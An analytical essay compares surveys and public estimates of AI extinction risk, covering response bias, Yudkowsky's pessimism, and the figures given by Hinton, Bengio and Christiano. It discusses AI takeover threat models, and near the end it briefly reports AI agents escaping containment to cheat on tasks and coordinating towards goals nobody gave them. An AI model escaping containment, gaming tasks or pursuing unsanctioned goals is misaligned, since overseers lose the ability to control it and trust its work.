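About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. If they were less worried than the rest, the 5% is too high, and the difference would not have to be dramatic. On the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. The median across everyone contacted would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents held that view:

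0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%.

A gap of nine percentage points between the two groups would therefore be enough to put the true median below 5%, though possibly only slightly.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had little reason to be more eager than others to take part. It adds that about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but many of them probably left before extinction first came up, on the third page. It also argues that a 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey sent to so many people. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and its results suggest a rate of roughly 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

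The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct questions, so their underrepresentation would lower the overall figure. These comparisons can't show whether, among similar researchers in the same laboratory, the more anxious were more likely to reply.

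A better test is to look at respondents with little prior interest in the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, the same as the full sample. Few people would spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of a danger they had barely considered, so an influx of committed worriers cannot explain the 5% median. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9% and may have raised the mean.

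Another breakdown by Grace and colleagues is harder to use because one of its figures is probably wrong. They report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and 34% of those who had thought little about it, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These two groups would then account for nearly all the high answers in the survey. It is hard to believe that almost none came from the roughly 970 people who had given the subject moderate thought.

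The results could still be biased in the opposite direction if people decline because they dislike the topic. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common Dietterich's attitude is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

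### Whether 5% means 5%

Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, which raises another doubt about the figure. Perhaps 5% is just what people write when they mean "small". A respondent who believes the chance is one in a million might not think to type 0.0001%.

AI Impacts answers that a respondent who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny probabilities too. The critics' best evidence is the experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when researchers had them answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of other rare events, with death by lightning put at 1 in 300,000. Grace says she knows of only one study with this result. She adds that if comparison with other rare events reliably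 lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk should give lower numbers than novices, but they give somewhat higher ones.

The reply counters the idea that respondents who say 5% really mean 0.0001%. It is weaker evidence that they can tell 5% from 2%, and the 2019 survey suggests that this distinction may be unreliable. Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that nobody knows exactly what disasters respondents had in mind. Some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, so "a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates what the median respondent said.

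Critics have also objected that the survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. Grace says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. The team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute the medians. If funders' interests had an effect, it would be on the choice of questions, which Dietterich had complained about. The record on that is mixed. Half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, but everyone was eventually asked about it.

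### A survey of worries

A team at University College London avoided that problem by letting researchers raise their own concerns. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in June and July 2024. They sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and malicious use, the most common category, for 10.6%. Misuse, misinformation and jobs came next.

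O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace objects in turn to the response rate of their London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the 4,260 responses they analysed equal about 4% of the invitations. They also excluded the fifth of completed questionnaires in which the respondent had not ticked a consent box.

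The two results do not conflict, because the London figure is the share of people who name a worry and Grace's median is a probability. Suppose every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, thought widespread misinformation was nearly certain, and named misinformation as the greater worry. Grace's median would be 5% and the London figure would be 0%. If every researcher instead gave extinction a 0.1% chance but named it as the greatest worry because it would be so terrible, Grace's median would be 0.1% and the London figure would be 100%.

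The two attitudes go together among Grace's respondents. In 2023, 86% of those asked said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the ten other scenarios listed. The full sample they belonged to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, since 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control and 1.0% concerned disempowerment. Coders could place an answer in up to three categories, so these figures may overlap, but together the three categories could cover as many as 8.4% of answers, not far below the top category. Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than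 a potential superintelligence. That conclusion fits poorly with their finding that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though respondents had to define AGI for themselves.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 wave, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in those three years, but the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can also want a slowdown because of lost jobs or cybercrime while still putting the probability of extinction at 5%.

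## Alignment researchers in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 and 2022, people who worked on AI risk full time published figures well above the 5% median in Grace's surveys. Two surveys of alignment and governance researchers came out a week apart in June 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began publishing a series of very bleak statements about humanity's chances that November. MIRI's leaders seem to have become gloomier since the mid-2010s, but the bigger change was in how openly they said so. There is little sign that estimates rose in the rest of the field during these years.

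### Two surveys a week apart

For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI put two questions to about 117 people. They were researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, plus some who had recently left OpenAI. The first question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

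*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of a similar group of researchers. The post covers only which kinds of catastrophe they considered most likely. One of the organisers gave the overall probability of catastrophe in a comment under Bensinger's results.

| | Bensinger | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | May 2021 | August 2020 |
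| Replies | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 75 of 135 (56%) |
| Outcome | A future "drastically" less valuable than it could have been | Extinction, or "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future |
| Cause | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted or intended | Any development, deployment or governance of AI that humanity could have handled differently |
| Deadline | None | None |
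| Answer format | Any number | A choice of 33 percentages |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | About 40% | 23% |

Clarke and colleagues also asked about the next 50 years, and got a median of 5% and a mean of 12%.

The median in the second survey was three times that in the first, which was collected nine months earlier. Both surveys came after GPT-3, however, and the organisers explain the difference by factors other than events between the two.

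### Why one median was three times the other

The definitions make the gap more puzzling. Clarke and colleagues included war, deliberate misuse and even, as they confirmed to a commenter, cases where humanity loses out by using AI too little, so their figure should have been the higher one. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would involve misaligned systems gaining influence over the future. Medians can't strictly be multiplied, but halving their overall estimate gives roughly 5% for something like the outcome to which Bensinger's respondents gave 30%.

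Some of the difference came from who answered. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% on the question about AI systems' behaviour, a mean of 80%. OpenAI staff averaged 21%, with a median of 26%. The 17 respondents who named no employer, some of whom may also have been at MIRI, averaged 45%. But MIRI cannot account for most of the gap, because respondents who named other employers averaged 28%, with a median of 26%.

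Bensinger thought the wider range of organisations might matter more. Clarke and colleagues had left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added many policy centres and smaller groups, so fewer of their respondents were AI researchers. Clarke and colleagues also asked for people who had spent time forming their own view of the risk, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics, including alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting.

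The surveys also differed in their answer format. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 percentages, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%, while Bensinger left a blank for a number. The list started at 0.0001%, and on Bensinger's screen it took three pages of scrolling to reach 65%. He argued that so many fine gradations at the low end made a low answer look normal. His own respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on disaster, and some had been following a forum argument in which he said so. He acknowledged that either fact could have pulled their answers up.

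His wording was also open to different readings. By "drastically less" he meant a loss of perhaps 10% or more of the future's value, but he didn't tell respondents this, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of it. One respondent who answered 50% added that the answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56%, but would have answered 38% to the question as literally worded. Respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey were uncertain too, rating their confidence in their answers at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

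Nobody tested these explanations separately. The main lesson for tracking opinion over time is that two teams could survey overlapping groups of specialists less than a year apart and get answers that differed by a factor of three.

Alexander (2021), in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, brought the newer survey to a larger audience and compared it with the older ones. Like Sophos in 2015, he mistook a probability for a share of respondents, writing that 5% of the experts in Grace's 2016 survey had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome.

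### Whether researchers had been holding back

Bensinger's results surprised Aird because they were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates in his spreadsheet, even though many of the earlier figures came from people at the same organisations. Another commenter replied that researchers might understate their estimates in public to avoid seeming strange, and admitted having done so by accident. The commenter had talked to two people likely to be put off by high figures, and noticed afterwards having given them uncharacteristically low probabilities of advanced AI within ten years.

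Bensinger agreed and listed reasons for a pessimist to keep quiet. Someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. A high figure might start a panic, which could push governments into bad regulation or companies into a race. And if the first few people to publish happen to be optimists, other optimists will feel more comfortable publishing too.

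Aird saw a problem with the theory that fear of looking odd was the main thing keeping estimates down. People had answered earlier surveys anonymously too, so those figures should also have been high. But the 2008 Oxford conference survey, Grace's survey and the one by Clarke and colleagues all gave lower figures. He remained confused, and guessed that a mixture of small effects was responsible.

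In 2017 Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent, drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. When he surveyed researchers in 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did. He attributed the gap partly to changes in the field since 2017 and partly to his original guess having been wrong. Nobody measured the share in 2017, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a change in the field.

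Clarke and colleagues asked respondents directly how their views had changed since their first year in the field. As of August 2020, 69% said they gave a lower probability to the field's original fear, the scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. They may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first, rather than become more optimistic overall. Most of the alternative scenarios had been prominent for only about four years.

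### What Yudkowsky said

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in a chatroom from a group of invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI published the transcript that November. He described the situation as "incredibly grim" and said he did not see a way out through hard work alone. His argument, as he gave it there and in later discussions, has five steps:

1. Some group builds an AI system that would kill everyone if it ran at full power without being aligned.
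2. Between three months and two years later, other groups can build one too, because researchers publish their methods, employees talk and intelligence agencies steal code.
3. At least one of these groups runs its system at full power.
4. To prevent this, the first group would have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everybody else. An AI capable of that is very dangerous itself.
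5. Nobody will know how to align such a system in the time available.

Yudkowsky had been surprised by the speed of AI progress. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI would gain abilities very fast, but thought this would need tricks such as a system rewriting its own code. By 2021 he had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how simple a general system could be and how much it improved with more computing power. To him, this meant that fast progress didn't require self-improvement, but also that AI might spend some time at an interesting level short of superintelligence. He wasn't sure whether that helped. His examples of systems that scaled were DeepMind's AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold 2. He thought GPT-3 did not scale, so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, but the most capable systems of the next five years were language models.

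He was just as gloomy about alignment research. In his view, almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects sure to produce a paper, and more money would only produce more poor work. He praised Christiano for attempting foundational ideas but thought all of them were wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late".

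Yudkowsky thought no politically plausible agreement could stop AGI for long. When a guest asked about making the public fear the research, he replied that this might delay AGI by three months or two years and would probably lead officials to demand their own AGI. He added a preface to the published version after the researcher Andrew Critch warned him that such gloom could be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is hopeless won't try it. In the preface he said that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

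The chat led into the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of long debates with outside researchers. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts raw. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Readers disagreed about how much of it was an April Fools' joke. Bensinger replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had both approved, that only the post's title and one of its answers were jokes, and that the despair was real. He explained "dignity" as a way for people to keep improving the odds a little at a time without needing to believe they would win. He denied that MIRI was giving up, or that everyone on its research team put the chance of success below 5%. As evidence, he cited the five answers from his own survey, three of which gave humanity at least a 30% chance.

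The post contains the phrase "0% probability", but Bensinger warned against taking it literally. Listing it as Yudkowsky's estimate would be a mistake, because it is a figure of speech.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out his full case for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points (Yudkowsky 2022). Before the list, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even without a proof of safety or an exact match with human values. He thought even this was far out of reach. He believed the problem could be solved in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expected doom because people would have to succeed within a couple of years and on the first dangerous attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to try again.

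### How far MIRI had moved since 2016

Soares's change of mind is the best documented at MIRI. In 2014, according to a *Financial Times* paraphrase that Bensinger quotes, Soares gave only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of success rose into double digits after the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, where the cooperative mood and some important people's grasp of the problem impressed him. It later fell again, once because politics had deteriorated and once because he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. The reasons Bensinger reports all concern people and institutions rather than any AI system.

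Bensinger says only that Yudkowsky, like Soares, had moved over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". He gives no figure for Yudkowsky around 2016, so the size of that change is unknown. But much of Yudkowsky's argument predated 2022. In *AGI Ruin* he complains that nobody else had written such a list, although he had been too busy to write one "for the last five years or so", which dates the analysis to about 2017. In 2015 Muehlhauser had already described people around MIRI as 65–85% confident of extinction, a range that includes three of the five MIRI answers in 2021.

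The policy on talking about the danger had clearly changed. Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had become less sure which actions would reduce it, and now thought the best hope was for many more people to discuss it candidly. So the openness resulted partly from the pessimism. It also continued after the debates, and MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research from then on.

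### Replies from less pessimistic researchers

Some of the first objections concerned how unusual Yudkowsky's view was. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a published chat, a researcher posting as adamShimi complained that nobody outside a core group at MIRI believed it was impossible to align systems built with current methods. Every other researcher he knew thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard. Several people replied that Yudkowsky had not called it impossible, but thought humanity would almost certainly fail to do it in time, which is compatible with "possible but very hard". Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, added that counting researchers proved little when people had chosen to enter the field because of their views. By the same method, one could cite all the machine learning researchers who saw no serious problem. adamShimi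 later apologised for his tone, but not for raising the issue.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress. According to MIRI's summary of the debates, Christiano held that systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology for AGI, and that decades of steadily increasing computing power would make it gradually and predictably more important. Yudkowsky expected a discovery whose timing nobody could predict, after which AI would very quickly gain world-changing abilities. If Christiano is right, developers will meet many alignment problems in systems too weak to kill anyone, and much less will depend on their first attempt to align a dangerous one.

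Ngo doubted that a useful AI had to be as dangerous as Yudkowsky supposed. Yudkowsky claimed that any system able to perform a pivotal act must search through possible futures for the plans that score best, and that such a system will by default treat human interference as an obstacle. Ngo did not find this idea very useful for predicting how real systems would behave. He also thought it had misled Yudkowsky in his early writing about self-improving AI, so the two spent a second session on it. Ngo expected fairly narrow systems to outdo humans at many kinds of scientific research, and he was hopeful about training AI with human feedback on tasks of limited scope.

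*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) closed the series. Shah also summarised the dispute in his Alignment Newsletter (2022), under a heading that divided the field into "optimists" and "pessimists". One reader of their discussion took Shah to be aiming at a gap in Yudkowsky's reasoning. Even if nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal, it doesn't follow that an AI whose goal came out partly by chance has, say, a 99% chance of ending up with one that is incompatible with human life. Someone could accept the premise and still estimate the chance at 20% or 50%, depending on how common goals humans could survive are among those that training produces.

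Steve Omohundro, the only guest in the September chat to give his name, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic. He wanted developers to use AI only where they could prove limits on its behaviour, with hardware that checked the proof before running the program. He noted that a language model had already proved 56% of the theorems in a standard collection, and he expected such provers to improve soon. Yudkowsky asked what theorem they would prove. One can prove that the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic stay small, but those errors are not the danger, and nobody knew how to express "this system is not trying to harm people" in terms of the network's billions of numbers. AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems, which removes one of the obstacles Omohundro had in mind but does not answer Yudkowsky's question.

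The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to *AGI Ruin*. In *On AGI Ruin* he wrote that the case rests largely on AGI spreading rapidly from one group to others, which would force humanity to succeed quickly and at the first attempt. He found this plausible but was "in no way confident in it". His doubt matters because Yudkowsky's argument needs every step to hold. Near-certainty of doom therefore requires near-certainty about each step, unless there are other routes to the same outcome. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%.

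One commenter on "Death with Dignity" disagreed with the post because he was less pessimistic, but he still put humanity's chance of success at only about 30%. A colleague of Yudkowsky's wrote in the same discussion that most people working full time on alignment had a far lower estimate of doom than he did.

### A similar community in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

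The median is almost the same as the 26% that Bensinger got in 2021 from people who named an employer other than MIRI. The resemblance may be a coincidence. The 2026 question sets a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it doesn't mention AI, so it covers extinction from any cause. One respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some attendees distinguished sharply. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not even be bad.

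Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Earlier dates correlated weakly with higher risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25). When asked where the field's next resources should go, respondents leaned slightly against adding more to work on misaligned AI takeover and strongly towards adding more to work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

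In 2020, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. In the discussion of the results, he put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. The lower number doesn't show that his estimate fell, because the 2020 figure had no deadline.

Several commenters objected to the guest list. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas associated with the effective altruism movement and a few offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He estimated that this group did perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Attendees had also received memos by some of the group's best-known members, and several of these memos promoted concern about human power grabs, so he was not surprised that the survey found support for working on the problem. An organiser accepted that the point about shared views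 was fair for an event about existential risk. But he said that many attendees had probably answered the survey before they read the memos, and that the most prominent memos later on were the ones attendees had voted for.

Another commenter named five camps that he thought the summit's outlook did not cover: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The net effect of these gaps on the median is unclear, because more people from MIRI or the pause movement would probably have raised it, while more academics would probably have lowered it. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away seldom become AI safety leaders, which would make the summit's risk estimates higher and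 its AGI dates earlier than those of experts in general.

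## Hinton, Bengio and the surge of 2023

In spring 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both far better known than anyone in MIRI's debates, began warning that AI might end humanity. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. Both had known the arguments about AI risk for years. Hinton mainly changed his view of when AI would overtake people, and his public estimate of the risk has hardly changed since 2024. Bengio put the risk at 20% in July 2023 and has since described large changes in his outlook without giving a new figure.

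### Hinton before and after ChatGPT

In 2015 Hinton told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Asked whether people could control such an AI, he compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In March 2023, Hinton told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. The interviewer also asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records that Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and said only that it was "not inconceivable". News articles then repeated those two words, often without his joke or his refusal to give a narrower estimate.

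In spring 2023, Hinton left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI freely. TechSpot quotes his reasoning at the time, which was to take the difference between AI five years earlier and AI now and "propagate it forwards". This is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and for someone who already doubted that people could control it, that is enough to raise the estimated risk over the next few decades.

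### Why digital models might learn better than brains

Hinton's new dates also came from an argument about hardware, which he set out in talks and interviews in May 2023. Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so the same weights work identically on any suitable machine, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. The copies can then learn together:

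1. Each copy studies different data and works out how every weight should change to improve its answers.
2. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
3. Every copy applies the average, and so benefits from data that only the others have seen.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because the strengths from one brain are useless in a brain with different wiring. A teacher has to explain or demonstrate, and pupils have to adjust their own connections until they can do the same. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion numbers at once. He compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

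Hinton also compared the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections, with the language models of the time, which had at most about a trillion. GPT-4 still stored far more facts than any one person knows, so he concluded that the standard way of training networks might be a better learning method than the brain's. For decades he had assumed that models would improve by becoming more like brains. The brain's remaining advantage is its low power use, which is about that of a light bulb.

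Hinton argues that a trained model should be compared with an educated adult instead of a newborn, because it can pick up a new task from a few examples. He is responding to the objection that a language model has to read far more text than a child ever hears.

Even if Hinton is right, shared learning is a reason to expect AI to learn faster than people, not to harm them. His case for harm relies on a separate claim. According to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*, he argued in August 2025 that powerful AI will inevitably develop goals such as survival and control, and that attempts to keep humans dominant over it will fail. Shared learning could also help with safety, since developers who train a dangerous behavior out of one copy can put the corrected weights into all the others.

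### The same 10–20% for different outcomes

Since 2024, Hinton has given nearly the same figure for several different events.

| Date | Outcome | Horizon | Hinton's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not inconceivable" |
| June 2024 | The "existential threat" from AI | None | Over 50% in his own view, 10–20% after allowing for other people's |
| December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
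| April 2025 | AI takeover | None | 10–20% |
| August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | None | 10–20% |
| About June 2026 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |

In June 2024, Hinton said he thought the risk was over 50%, but didn't give that figure because other people thought it was lower. Taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew, he put it at 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the "more than 50 percent" but leaves out the figure Hinton prefers to give. Because his public figure depends partly on his colleagues' opinions, it could stay at 10–20% while he became much more worried, as long as they didn't.

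Hinton gave his December 2024 figure in a BBC radio interview, which Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* also reports. Asked whether he had changed his mind about an earlier estimate of one in ten, he said "Not really" and gave 10–20%. When the interviewer remarked that the number was going up, he replied, "If anything." He had already given 10–20% that June, so any revision was small and came before the interview, although the Guardian's headline was that he had shortened the odds.

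In April 2025 Hinton gave the same range for AI taking control, and Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him calling it a "wild guess". A takeover should be more likely than extinction caused by a takeover, because people might survive one. In a public discussion with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he called such numbers "gut feelings". The source for the 2026 entry is Puresource News, an obscure site, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also reported his estimate as 10–20% that September.

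Hinton has in effect said that he doesn't calculate these figures. He uses them to express a belief that the danger is serious but far from certain, so small differences between them are not meaningful. They still suggest that his public alarm has not risen steadily since 2023.

### Bengio's account of having looked away

Bengio had also known the arguments since long before ChatGPT. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had been exposed to them for more than a decade, through the research literature, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his own student David Krueger. When Wiblin reminded him that he had apparently called such worries "ridiculous" in The New York Times in 2019, Bengio said he thought he had been referring to the *Terminator* films. But he admitted "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so distant that people would enjoy AI's benefits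 well before it arrived.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) writes that he had told himself any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning and attributes it to his wish to feel good about his work.

ChatGPT made this harder to believe. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) describe Bengio experimenting with it in early 2023 while thinking about his one-year-old grandchild. He wondered whether, in 20 years, the child would have a life, or live in a democracy. He already knew that neural networks were hard to control. He told Wiblin that reason alone would not have been enough, and that love for his children overcame the urge to look the other way.

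If this account is right, much of Bengio's change of view was a delayed response to old arguments, after ChatGPT showed him that he had less time than he had assumed. A sceptic could object that fear for a grandchild can distort judgement just as pride in one's work can. Wiblin raised a similar problem, saying he was frustrated when people dismissed his beliefs as the product of science fiction. Bengio agreed that each argument needs an answer on its merits. He said he had looked for reassurance from people who thought AI would be fine, but they had not convinced him. He accepts that he may still be wrong.

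In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC News that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have rounded down or allowed for something else. Unlike Hinton's takeover figure, the 20% includes deliberate misuse by people. One public list has given Bengio's p(doom) as 50%, probably because its compiler mistook his probability of human-level AI for his probability of disaster.

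That October, Bengio (2023) gave the same two reasons for concern in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, but did not give a percentage. He wrote that AI with superhuman abilities might emerge within a few years and that nobody could guarantee control over it.

### Was Bengio more optimistic in 2026?

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier and had no idea how to solve the problem. He was now hopeful because of Scientist AI, a design he was developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in 2025. Developers now train models to imitate people and to please them, and Bengio thinks both can give a model goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true,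 without having goals of its own. Developers could first use it to check the actions other AI systems were about to take and block those that seemed likely to cause harm.

By April he was more confident still. He told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had identified conditions under which such a system would almost certainly not cause harm of its own accord. He had also extended the design to systems that act in the world. He now thought a small group using AI to seize lasting power was more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, because he could see a way to prevent the latter.

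So Bengio had become more optimistic that a solution exists, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on whether companies adopt it in time. Suppose his confidence in the method rose from 20% to 80%, but the chance of companies adopting a working method in time was 25%. The chance of this method preventing disaster would then rise from 5% to 20%. In the same interview, he complained that leading companies were too absorbed in competing to consider a different approach. According to the episode's introduction, critics argue that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter.

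His statements that autumn were much darker. On 11 September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent cases in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Five days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). In late November, the headline of a CBS News interview quoted him as saying "we're racing towards huge dangers".

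He may still support the method he praised in January, since his complaint was that companies were racing ahead without a solution. But he put no number on either his optimism or his alarm, so his estimate could now be above or below 20%.

*AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Bengio's prediction of major risks within five to ten years. The article is dated May 2026 but reprints a story from October 2025, so it describes his views before the January interview. In it he also says that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is the level of risk at which he thinks people should act, and it should not be recorded as his estimate.

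### Christiano's several numbers

Christiano gave his best-known figure on the *Bankless* podcast in late April 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In the same conversation, he put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports both numbers, but its headline mentions only the 50%.

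He published his itemised estimates on 27 April because people had misread the podcast figures. The estimates included the 22% for takeover, the 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future (the "50-50"), and an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was closely related to his job. Fortune's article with the 50% figure appeared six days later.

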